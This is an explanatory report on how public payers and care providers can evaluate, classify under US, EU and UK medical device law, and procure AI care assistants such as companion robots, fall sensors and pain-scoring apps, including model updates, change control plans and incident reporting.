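# How public health systems should evaluate and procure AI care assistants

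## What AI care assistants are and who decides whether the public pays

An AI care assistant is an AI system that talks with, monitors or supports a person receiving care, or supports the staff who look after them. Most of these people need long-term care, which is help with daily living (washing, dressing, eating, taking medicines) over months or years, at home or in a care home. In the UK this is usually called social care. Taxpayers and public insurers fund much of it, so public bodies increasingly have to decide whether to pay for AI care assistants too.

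Health systems have long made such decisions about drugs and devices, using methods that rely on the product staying the same. A tablet in its fifth year on sale contains the same molecule as the tablet in the trial. AI care assistants offer no such guarantee, because many run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a supplier can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name or casing.

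### Four kinds of assistant

Conversational companions and check-in callers speak directly with the person, through a device at home or by telephone. ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, resembles a small lamp with a swivelling head next to a touch screen. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the device lights up and speaks when its user enters the room, suggests stretching exercises, gives medication reminders and calls chosen relatives. Unlike an ordinary smart speaker, which waits for a command, ElliQ starts the conversation. Private customers pay a $250 initiation fee and at least $40 a month, while some public programmes, including New York's Office for the Aging, provide it free.

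Sensor and acoustic monitoring works in the background. *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for care providers in England, lists sensors that track movement, sound, breathing, heart rate and changes in gait, and that alert staff when something looks wrong. Its examples include the Nobi Smart Lamp, an optical sensor that care homes use to prevent falls, and night-time acoustic monitoring at the care provider WCS Care. Acoustic systems spare residents some of the nightly checks that would otherwise wake them. The guidance also describes such systems as able to "think independently", but this overstates what they do. The software compares signals with patterns and sends an alert, and someone still has to respond in person.

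Clinical aids help staff judge a person's condition. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say that they are in pain, and pain-assessment software such as PainChek, an Australian smartphone app, is designed to help caregivers detect it. The software analyses an image of the face for muscle movements that indicate pain, guides the caregiver through observations of how the person moves and sounds, and combines the two into a score. Clinical aids are the assistants most like conventional medical devices, because the score can influence whether someone gets a painkiller.

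Tools for staff write notes, assessments and care plans. Magic Notes, from the British company Beam, records a social worker's conversation with a client and drafts the paperwork from it. The person receiving care may never see the tool, but an assessment can determine how many hours of help they get. The Department of Health and Social Care tells providers that care staff must review any care plan that AI helped to write, and warns that evidence for truly personalised AI care plans is limited.

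AARP, the American organisation for older people, divides the field differently. It groups early uses under assessments, diagnosis and treatment support, help for family caregivers, monitoring, and care navigation, and describes most current tools as pilots. The categories in every scheme overlap. For example, a product sold as a companion does part of a nurse's job if it gives medication reminders.

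### How an assistant changes after purchase

The most abrupt change comes when the supplier replaces the model. Most makers of care products rent a large language model from a company such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic and build around it, rather than train their own. The ElliQ robot has changed a great deal under the same name. *Intuition Robotics partners with NY State Office for the Aging* (Wessling, 2022) reported that New York's ageing office agreed in May 2022 to place ElliQ with more than 800 older people. *Intuition Robotics Releases ElliQ 3 Robot With Upgraded Hardware* (2024) reported that the next hardware version added a large language model, and The Robot Report has since described an ElliQ that combines several. The 2024 launch does not by itself mean that robots already in New York homes changed, but an agency that judged ElliQ on its 2022 behaviour and ordered more in 2024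 would have received a substantially different product.

Model companies now move much faster than that. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis is an independent testing firm, and one of its measures is more relevant to care than most. The firm takes the factual questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed wrong instead of declining to answer.

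Leading models' scores vary widely. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported figures ranging from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Argon's successor, Carbon, at 11%. Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 55% and 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

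Google's Argon model answered 48% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 4% of the remainder, or about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its newer model, Carbon, answered 58% correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the remainder, or nearly 5 per 100. Carbon gave more right answers but more than twice as many wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which may be greater for a frail person asking about tablets at night than for Google's typical customer.

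These are tests of general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes 3,000 open questions that models answer without tools, within a test suite that is mainly text and in English. The results don't show how a companion would respond to a user who says she has fallen. A care product also adds its own instructions and records to the model, which could raise or lower the guessing rate. The figures do show that replacing a model can greatly change a behaviour that matters in care, and that a buyer can't tell from a higher overall score whether that behaviour has improved or worsened. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' overall index but dropped 14 points on one test of answering questions about software, because it omitted key facts more often than its predecessor. For a council whose social workers rely on AI-drafted assessments, those omissions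 would matter more than the two-point gain.

An assistant's behaviour also changes when the model stays the same but someone alters the configuration, meaning the instructions, data sources, safeguards and permissions that shape how the model behaves in one service. A supplier might lower the noise level at which a night monitor wakes the staff, or let a companion message a user's daughter without asking first. Even a change that seems certain to help may not improve results. Gemini 4 Neon has four effort levels, which control how much work the model does on a task. Artificial Analysis tested it on answering questions from long PDF documents and measured scores of 33.4% at the second-highest level and 28.0% at the highest. Part of that gap may be chance, since the test has only 100 tasks, but the result is a poor basis for assuming that more effort is always safer.

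Intuition Robotics advertises that ElliQ stores each person's preferences, relationships and routines and adapts over time, and says the average relationship lasts more than 600 days. The company told The Robot Report that ElliQ can also adjust its personality somewhat to fit each user. This personalisation is much of the appeal. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, values that ElliQ remembers details about him. It also means that two neighbours with the same model and settings end up with different assistants, and that a buyer who tests a new unit is not testing the assistant that a long-term user has.

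Drift is an unintended change in performance that occurs when the software stays the same but the conditions around it change. For example, an acoustic monitor that worked well in spring can start to miss things after a care home admits frailer residents or installs a noisy ventilation system. Staff habits can change too. A worker who read every AI-drafted care plan closely in the first month may be skimming them by the sixth, so the plans get little of the human review that the guidance requires.

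A pain-scoring app that stores no user data between sessions changes mainly through supplier updates and drift, whereas a companion can change in all four ways, sometimes at once, as when a new model starts using two years of memories that an older model helped to collect. AARP singles out agentic systems (ones that carry out tasks on their own) and self-correcting ones, because they can compound errors at a scale that people struggle to detect and reverse.

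### The chain of decisions

Public funding for a medical product typically depends on five decisions. Different groups make these decisions, and each group assumes that some aspect of the product will stay the same.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they ask | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market approval | A medical device regulator or, in the EU, a certification body; for many low-risk devices, the manufacturer itself | Is the product safe, and does it perform as the manufacturer states? | The version on file is the version on sale, and major changes come back for review |
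| Health technology assessment | A national assessment body | Does it work better than present care, for whom, and is it worth the cost? | The version in the studies is the version people will get |
| Coverage | A payer, such as a national health service or an insurer | Will we fund this type of product, for whom and on what terms? | Products of one type stay similar enough for one rule |
| Procurement | A hospital, council or care provider | Which supplier, at what price, under what contract? | The product will match the tender until the contract ends |
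| Monitoring | The manufacturer, the regulator, the buyer and front-line staff | Does it still work, and has it harmed anyone? | Somebody will notice a change and know which version was running |

Market approval has the most developed process for handling changes to a product, since some regulators will approve a list of future modifications in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. But a medical device regulator reviews a product only if its intended purpose, as stated by the manufacturer, makes it a medical device. A product intended to score pain qualifies, but one intended to keep someone company may not. If it doesn't, the buyer may be the first public official to examine it.

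Coverage and procurement are easy to confuse. In a coverage decision, a payer agrees to pay for a type of product, such as hearing aids for adults with a certain degree of hearing loss. In procurement, a buyer chooses one supplier's hearing aid and signs a contract.

Health technology assessment (HTA) is probably the least familiar of the five. Analysts compare the product with an alternative, normally the care that people get now. They gather trials and other studies, estimate how much health the product adds and how much money it costs or saves, and present the results to a committee that advises the payer. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the body responsible for HTA. Researchers have already written a definition of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, for NICE. An assessment often takes most of a year. At Google's recent pace,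 the model a product runs on could change several times before the committee met.

To compare a hip operation with a heart drug, assessors need a common unit, and many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is one year of life in full health. A year in a state that people rate at half of full health counts as 0.5, so two such years make one QALY. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall sensor raises a resident's quality of life from 0.60 to 0.65 for four years. The gain is 0.05 times 4, or 0.2 QALYs. If the sensor adds £3,000 to the cost of care over that time, the payer spends £15,000 per QALY, which it can compare with the cost per QALY of other options.

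The QALY is a poor measure of a companion robot's benefits, because the robot may make a person's week more bearable without changing their health. Researchers built the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) to measure such benefits. It uses survey questions about eight parts of life: personal cleanliness, the state of the home, food and drink, safety, social contact, occupation, control over daily life, and dignity. The answers are weighted by how much people value each part and combined into a score. *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care* (Hoskins and van Ark, 2025) treats this score as social care's equivalent of the QALY.

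### Who pays for long-term care

Long-term care often skips the middle of this chain. English councils spent more than £27 billion on adult social care in 2023/24, according to Hoskins and van Ark, and a council can buy an assistant without waiting for NICE. In the United States, individual states pay for much home care through various programmes and waivers, and an ageing office put ElliQ into New York homes. Elsewhere, a long-term care insurer may hold the budget. These payers often have no HTA body to advise them, so coverage and procurement become a single decision, which may be made by an official with a small innovation budget and little evidence beyond the supplier's brochure.

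The buyer is often a private organisation. Private organisations ran 97% of England's local care units in 2024, and the health department addresses its AI guidance to providers. A care home can install sensors on its own initiative and recover the cost through the fees it charges councils and residents. When councils pay those fees, the public pays for the sensors without anyone having decided that it should.

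Residents also pay for care, under a means test. In England, a person with assets above £23,250 funds their own care in full. Below that limit, the council counts every £250 above £14,250 as £1 of weekly income, so someone with £20,250 contributes as though they had an extra £24 a week. The value of a person's home counts only if they move into a care home. If an assistant keeps a homeowner with few savings at home for longer, as its maker promises, the council may therefore pay for more months of home care while the family keeps the house. The council that buys the product may end up spending more even if the care system as a whole saves money.

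An official in that position has to ask the assessor's questions (does it work, for whom, and compared with what) during an ordinary purchase, and will have little evidence to go on. *A New Era of Care* (2026), from the American charity the National Council on Aging, mapped AI tools against 40 responsibilities of home care workers and their agencies. It found very few rigorous, independent evaluations that confirmed vendors' claims.

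## Working out which rules a product falls under

A buyer with little evidence about a product can at least find out whether anyone else has checked it. The answer depends on whether the law treats the product as a medical device, a wellness product or ordinary office software. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the main test is the manufacturer's stated intended purpose, so identical software from two companies could be a medical device in one case and not in the other.

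The rules a product falls under can depend on how the company words its claims. *General Wellness* (2026), from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives two examples. If a company claims that its software helps treat an anxiety disorder, the software is not a wellness product. But it can be one if the company says that it tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety".

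Payers use the category "assistive equipment" more than regulators do, and it includes both medical devices and other products. The FDA counts a beach wheelchair as a wellness product but says it might regulate artificial legs for walking as devices. In the EU, compensating for a disability is a medical purpose. A supplier's description of a product as "assistive" therefore doesn't establish which rules apply to it.

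### The American tests

The FDA's wellness policy covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. A company may make claims about weight, fitness, relaxation, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep and sexual function. It may also mention certain chronic diseases if experts broadly accept that healthy habits help with them. A product does not count as low-risk if it is invasive or implanted, or if it uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls. Companionship is not among the permitted claims, but a companion sold without any health claim generally falls outside the legal definition of a device anyway.

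A product can lose its wellness status because of how it is advertised, what it displays or what it does. For example, the FDA rules out claims of medical-grade accuracy and alerts that recommend specific clinical action. It allows a notification that seeing a health professional may be helpful, as long as the notification doesn't name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal or recommend treatment. The product also can't send ongoing alerts to manage a condition.

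A companion robot can contain both wellness software and wellness hardware, which US law treats differently. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that wellness software is not legally a device, while wellness hardware may be a device for which the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules.

A separate policy covers software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

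- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

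Software that gives such advice to patients or caregivers is a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk functions. The FDA defines a health professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. That includes nurses and clinical social workers but apparently not unlicensed home aides. The distinction matters in long-term care, where aides do much of the work, because software giving the same advice could be exempt if a nurse uses it but regulated if an aide does.

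Sensor data also makes the exemption harder to get. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software uses a lung patient's age and average daily steps to give a clinician a list of follow-up options. But software is a device if it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts a clinician when the patient deteriorates. An app that scores pain from a photograph of someone's face is probably a device too, because the FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image.

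### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. It does not cover software for lifestyle and wellbeing. Regulators look for the intended purpose in the label, the instructions, the sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, so a medical claim in a brochure can bring a product under the MDR even if the instructions avoid medical language.

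Rule 11 of the MDR sets the risk class for software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). Software that monitors bodily processes is also in IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I, where manufacturers normally declare their own compliance. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent certification organisation) has to check compliance.

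The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, so this criterion excludes most class I software. Annex III of the Act also lists sensitive uses that are high-risk whether or not the product is a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

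Annex III can make office software high-risk, because one of its listed uses is evaluating, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for essential benefits or services. A tool that only transcribes a social worker's visit is probably not high-risk, but one that recommends how many hours of home care the client should get may well be, even though no device regulator would review it. The European Commission has issued guidelines on such classifications, but they were still drafts when the law firm Paul, Weiss published *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

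The rules for medical devices could change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the MDR and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the AI Act's requirements for medical devices would in effect move into the MDR, which would take precedence. The *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would also amend the part of the MDR that contains Rule 11.

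Manufacturers favour a single set of rules. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, argues that a company making cancer-detection software already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, so a separate AI procedure would only duplicate that work. *Medical AI at Risk*, from the campaign group Health Action International, objected to a similar change during the Omnibus negotiations, because devices would still be called high-risk but lose the obligations that make the label meaningful. The objection has some force, because only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products on the part of the list to which devices would move. Patients' protection would therefore depend on how much of the rest of the Act lawmakers wrote into device law.

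Member states kept both sets of duties in the Omnibus, and the debate has moved to the MDR revision, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Member states also have a position. In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, welcomed progress on the reform but warned that fewer independent checks, which its members are paid to do, would create safety gaps. In mid-2026, the Council of the EU (2026) reported that Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. Until a new law applies, AI devices that need a notified body are still due to become high-risk in August 2028.

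### The British position

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and meets the definition in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025) explains that manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance, while independent approved bodies assess medium- and high-risk ones. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, which classifies software under Rule 11. Great Britain's regulations predate that rule, so the same software may be in a lower class there than in Northern Ireland.

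The MHRA describes note-taking tools and chatbots in that document but gives neither its own class, so the general test applies to both. A tool that records what a social worker and client said has no obvious medical purpose, whereas one that suggests a diagnosis does. Summaries are harder to classify because the software omits some of what was said and a clinician may act on what remains. The MHRA also mentions newer services that give patients a record of a consultation and advice based on it, and the advice brings them much closer to being medical devices.

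General chatbots show the weakness of relying on intended purpose. The MHRA cites a survey in which just under 1 in 10 people said they used chatbots more often than any other source for health and care information. But a chatbot doesn't become a medical device because people use it this way if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use. A UK government report that gathers evidence for a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare notes that AI outside the device rules may still be subject to data protection or consumer law. Those laws can protect people's records and help with misleading advertising, but they don't require a clinical evaluation before sale.

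### One companion, four features

Suppose a public agency has placed a companion robot in several hundred homes, and the supplier then adds features one at a time. The table gives the likely classification in each jurisdiction, though a real classification would depend on the supplier's exact claims.

| Feature | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and suggests activities | Not a device, or a wellness product | Not a device | Not a device |
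| Reminds the user to take tablets | Unclear; probably low-risk and unenforced | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Comments on symptoms and their causes | Device | Device, class IIa or higher; high-risk AI from August 2028 | Device; class depends on the claims |
| Alerts a nurse when pulse and oxygen readings worsen | Device | Device, class IIa or IIb; high-risk AI from August 2028 | Device, probably with independent assessment |

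If the robot only chats, it does not need review by a medical device regulator. But since August 2026, the AI Act has required its maker to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A single notice may not help someone with dementia who later forgets it. The robot would also fall under Annex III if it inferred emotions from a user's voice or face.

Medication reminders, which ElliQ already gives, are the hardest function to classify. A reminder to take a prescribed drug concerns treatment, so it doesn't fit easily within the American wellness category. But an alarm that repeats a schedule someone else entered does little more than a kitchen timer, and regulators have little reason to act on it. The classification changes if the robot works out the dose, since the FDA counts software that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient as a medical device.

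Commenting on symptoms crosses the line in all three places. Suppose a woman tells the robot she feels dizzy. In the US, a robot that suggests she might want to speak to her doctor can probably remain a wellness product, but one that says her blood pressure tablets may be the cause is giving a patient medical advice. The robot's classification can therefore depend on a single sentence, and a large language model writes new sentences each time. The supplier can instruct the model not to give medical advice, but a new model may follow that instruction less reliably.

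Under EU law, a robot that gives medical advice may still be classed as a wellness product, because the class depends on the purpose the manufacturer has declared.

A product can alert someone without being a medical device. The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a diet tracker that alerts a family member or healthcare provider to unhealthy eating. The robot's status is different because it analyses vital signs for deterioration and prompts a nurse to act quickly. The FDA is concerned here about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when they have little time to think.

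If the robot could already receive pulse and oxygen readings, the supplier could add the last three features remotely. An overnight update could turn a product that needed no approval into one that needs a certificate. The manufacturer must legally get the certificate before releasing the update, but an agency that checked the robot's status only when it signed the contract may not notice if the manufacturer fails to do so.

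Updates also affect when the AI Act's duties apply. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model in a companion looks like a significant change, though some suppliers will probably argue otherwise. Others may put off useful improvements to keep their exemption.

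### Products that no regulator has examined

Many companions will therefore reach public buyers without any regulator having examined their safety or benefits. The FDA says that a product's inclusion in its wellness policy does not show that it is safe or effective. The agency doesn't intend to check whether low-risk wellness products meet its rules on manufacturing quality or on reporting injuries, so a lack of recorded problems may only mean that nobody was recording them. Even the CE mark, which shows that a device complies with EU law, rests on the manufacturer's own declaration for most class I software. A buyer should ask the supplier for the intended purpose and legal class of each feature, and compare the answer with the brochure and with what the assistant actually says.

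There is a good case for leaving low-risk products alone. If apps that play soothing music or suggest a walk needed clinical evidence, small companies would struggle to sell them, and some lonely people would use a general chatbot instead. The UK government report records concerns that over-regulation could slow access to useful technology and burden care providers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's earlier decision-support guidance complained that it stifled innovation with conditions Congress had never set. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 revisions of both American policies as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They add that, unusually, the agency issued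 both without asking for public comment.

The weak point is how regulators judge low risk. The FDA's examples of products that fail its risk test are sunlamps, implants, lasers, nerve stimulators and a fitness product that draws blood, all of which can injure the body directly. A companion is more likely to do harm by giving a confident wrong answer, or by reassuring someone who should have called for help. That risk is small for a healthy 40-year-old, who can look things up or ask a friend, but larger for someone who has dementia, lives alone and has talked to the robot every day for two years. The FDA worries about automation bias among trained clinicians, and this person is far less able than a clinician to catch a mistake.

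Light regulation seems right for most products that only chat, since regulators can't know who will use them. But a public agency buying companions for frail people does know, so it should require evidence appropriate to those users, whatever the product's legal class.

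## Using medical device approval and surveillance, and knowing their gaps

When an AI care assistant counts as a medical device, the buyer can build on what the law already requires of the manufacturer. Before the sale, the manufacturer must show that a particular version is safe and performs as stated, though for many low-risk products it keeps the evidence only in its own files. After the sale, it must collect complaints and report serious harm. Lawmakers wrote both sets of duties for products that stay the same, so both have gaps when applied to AI care assistants.

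### Freeze the product or let it learn

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes a dilemma regulators face once they have judged an AI product safe and effective. They can let the company sell only the version they reviewed, or let it sell software that keeps learning. If they lock the product, patients wait for improvements until the company applies again, and a fall sensor that can't recognise a fall from a new type of low bed will keep missing those falls. If they let the software learn, the sensor may improve every week, but nobody outside the company will have tested the version in use.

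Babic and colleagues think this choice gets more attention than it deserves, because a locked product can go wrong too. They name three causes. Covariate shift means the people or conditions have changed. Concept drift means the same signal now indicates something else. For example, a slow walk may stop predicting falls once the home has given everyone a walking frame. Instability means nearly identical inputs produce very different outputs, as when two photographs of one face, taken seconds apart, give different pain scores. They conclude that regulators should monitor products continuously, in the settings where people use them.

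That argument still holds. But monitoring detects a bad change only after it has reached patients, so it doesn't settle which changes a company may make without asking first.

### A plan for changes, part by part

The main way to handle changes to an approved device so far is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer states in advance which changes it wants to make and how it will test them. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The *Summary minutes* (2026) of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a British advisory body, list three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the methods for making and controlling them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA asks for the same three parts.

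A hypothetical app scores pain in people with dementia using a video of their face and a caregiver's checklist. Its numbers are also invented.

The description of changes specifies what will change and what won't. Here the company wants to retrain its face-reading model up to twice a year on new recordings, and to support new phone cameras. Trained care staff will still use the app to score pain on the same scale, for the same kind of resident. A regulator couldn't assess a promise to "improve the model", because it sets no limit on what the next version might do.

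The test protocol covers data, retraining, pass marks and release. The company keeps a set of recordings that it never uses for training. They include 400 assessments in which two nurses independently found that the resident was in pain, and the approved version detects 344 of them (86%). A new version passes if it detects at least 86%, raises no more false alarms than the approved version, and has a detection rate no more than three percentage points lower in any of several groups, such as residents whose faces are partly paralysed after a stroke.

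Suppose the first retrained version detects 360 of the 400 cases of pain, or 90%. In the stroke group, however, it detects only 35 of 50 cases (70%), while the approved version detected 40 (80%). The new version fails and the old one stays in use, although the new one would have detected more pain overall. The company may well object that a difference of five cases could be chance. A better protocol would have tested more stroke patients, and the company can now do so. I think a buyer should still want the rule kept, because the residents who would lose out are the ones least able to complain.

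In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how its tests control the risks. Detecting more pain leads to more painkillers, some of which cause drowsiness and falls, so the limit on false alarms matters. The assessment should also cover the cumulative effect of updates. If each version is allowed to score three points lower than the one before it, performance for the stroke group could fall by 15 points over five updates without any update failing its test. The company can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one the regulator originally approved.

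There should also be rules for releasing a new version. The company might send it to five care homes first, tell staff what has changed, and restore the old version if results worsen.

Passing a test on stored recordings doesn't show how the app performs at night in a dim bedroom. At their March 2026 meeting, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed on the need to consider building surveillance into these plans, so that evidence accumulates as a product changes. They also asked what performance data a regulator can see through a plan, and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. Both questions matter to buyers, who get little reassurance from a plan if only the manufacturer sees the results.

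The United States has had a legal basis for such plans since December 2022. Under a related rule in the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. In Britain, the National Commission concluded that the current framework makes timely updates difficult, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

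### Changes that don't fit into a plan

A PCCP lets a company improve a product but not turn it into a different one. The pain app's plan would not cover recommending a dose of morphine, which is a new purpose, or selling the app to untrained relatives, who may hold the phone badly or skip parts of the checklist. Under the ordinary rules, an American manufacturer judges whether a change outside the plan could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and applies to the FDA if so. A buyer therefore can't assume that the FDA has seen every such change.

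Open-ended conversation is much harder to plan for than a pain score. The company can compare the pain app's score with two nurses' judgement, but a companion robot talks about any subject its user raises. The right response to "I feel a bit funny" depends on what the person said yesterday, which tablets they take and whether they usually play things down. The robot can also answer the same question differently each time. At a roundtable that the trade association techUK held for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, companies acknowledged that traditional assurance assumes predictable behaviour, which such systems don't have.

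Rare errors make testing harder still. Suppose a new model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 5,000. If the company tests 1,000 conversations, it has about an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. Once 1,000 people each have five conversations a day with the robot, the error will occur about once a day.

The manufacturer may not control the change either. If it rents its language model from another company, that company decides when to alter or withdraw the model. A plan to restore the old version is of little use if that company no longer offers it.

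A plan could still cover some of what a companion robot does. The manufacturer could write 2,000 test conversations in which someone mentions chest pain, a fall or suicidal thoughts, and commit to releasing a new version only if it alerts a human in every one. That would help protect people who describe an emergency clearly, but it would do little to check the robot's other conversations.

### Who has to report what

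Once a device is on sale, regulators depend mainly on reports from its manufacturer. The table lists the basic duties, with time limits in calendar days unless otherwise noted.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers and importers; hospitals and nursing homes | Manufacturers | Manufacturers |
| Death | 30 days; 10 working days for hospitals and nursing homes | 10 days | 10 days |
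| Other serious harm | 30 days; 10 working days for hospitals and nursing homes | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated |
| Threat needing urgent action | 5 working days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Regular safety reports | Not required for most devices | Every one or two years from class IIa; a simpler report for class I | Every one or two years from class IIa; a simpler report for class I |

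The British column reflects regulations that took effect on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to gather safety data actively under a written plan, and they brought Great Britain close to EU practice. In both places, manufacturers must also report trends, meaning significant rises in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. All three systems cover some near misses. For example, an American manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

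Even a short reporting deadline starts only when the manufacturer learns of the event. American nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer. Home care agencies and families have no such duty, although many assistants will be used in private homes. In Britain, staff and the public can report through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) found that some health professionals didn't know the scheme covers devices, and that professionals blamed workload for under-reporting of safety incidents in general. Care workers probably know the scheme less well than doctors do.

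### What the American records contain

The United States publishes its medical device reports, so researchers can check which problems are being reported. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched AI devices with the FDA's database of adverse events. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 devices, an average of little more than one per device. Most came from two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. They concluded that the database is not adequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective.

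The small number of reports is weak evidence that the devices rarely cause harm, because many reports don't contain enough information to tell whether the AI contributed to a problem. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 described a problem that might involve the AI. In another 148, they couldn't tell whether it was involved.

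Recalls provide a different kind of evidence, since they happen after a company or regulator has decided that something needs fixing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for recalls of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

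These figures need careful interpretation because the FDA's term "recall" includes corrections that leave the product in place, so a software recall may simply be a repair by update. A company that monitors its product closely may also recall it more often than a careless one. The link between recalls and missing validation is only a correlation, but it is plausible because a company that hasn't tested its software on patients is likely to discover problems after the sale. The timing of recalls is more useful to buyers. An assistant in its first year on the market deserves closer attention than one that has been in use for five years, and a major update should restart that period of closer attention.

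These studies offer little evidence about care assistants specifically. Most AI devices on the FDA's list are for radiology, where a trained specialist usually looks at the same scan. A care worker using an AI pain score often has no second opinion to check it against, and someone alone with a talking robot has nobody else there to notice its mistakes.

### Harm that nobody reports

People normally report a device when they notice that it has failed. This works fairly well for a hoist, because anyone present can see the sling tear and the resident fall, but less well for AI, which can do harm without any comparable event.

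Incident reporting can miss a gradual decline in performance, for example. A fall sensor might detect 90% of falls in January and 80% in December. A care home with five falls a month would go from one missed fall every two months to one a month, which staff could easily put down to bad luck. Across 200 such homes, missed falls would rise from 100 to 200 a month. The decline would be obvious to anyone who pooled the data, but no single home has a reason to file a report. EU law counts a deterioration in performance as an incident, but someone has to measure the deterioration before it can be reported.

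Unequal performance is even less visible. If the pain app scores residents with darker skin too low, each low score looks like a resident in little pain. These residents can't correct the scores, because the app is used for people who can't report their own pain. The harm appears only when someone compares the scores with an independent judgement of pain across groups of residents.

People may not recognise bad advice when they receive it. Suppose an AI companion tells a man that his dizziness is probably tiredness, and he goes to bed and has a stroke in the night. His daughter doesn't know about the conversation, the hospital records a stroke, and the only record of the advice is on the manufacturer's servers. The device did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. If the companion is not legally a medical device, device law does not require its maker to report the case, even if the maker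 finds out about it.

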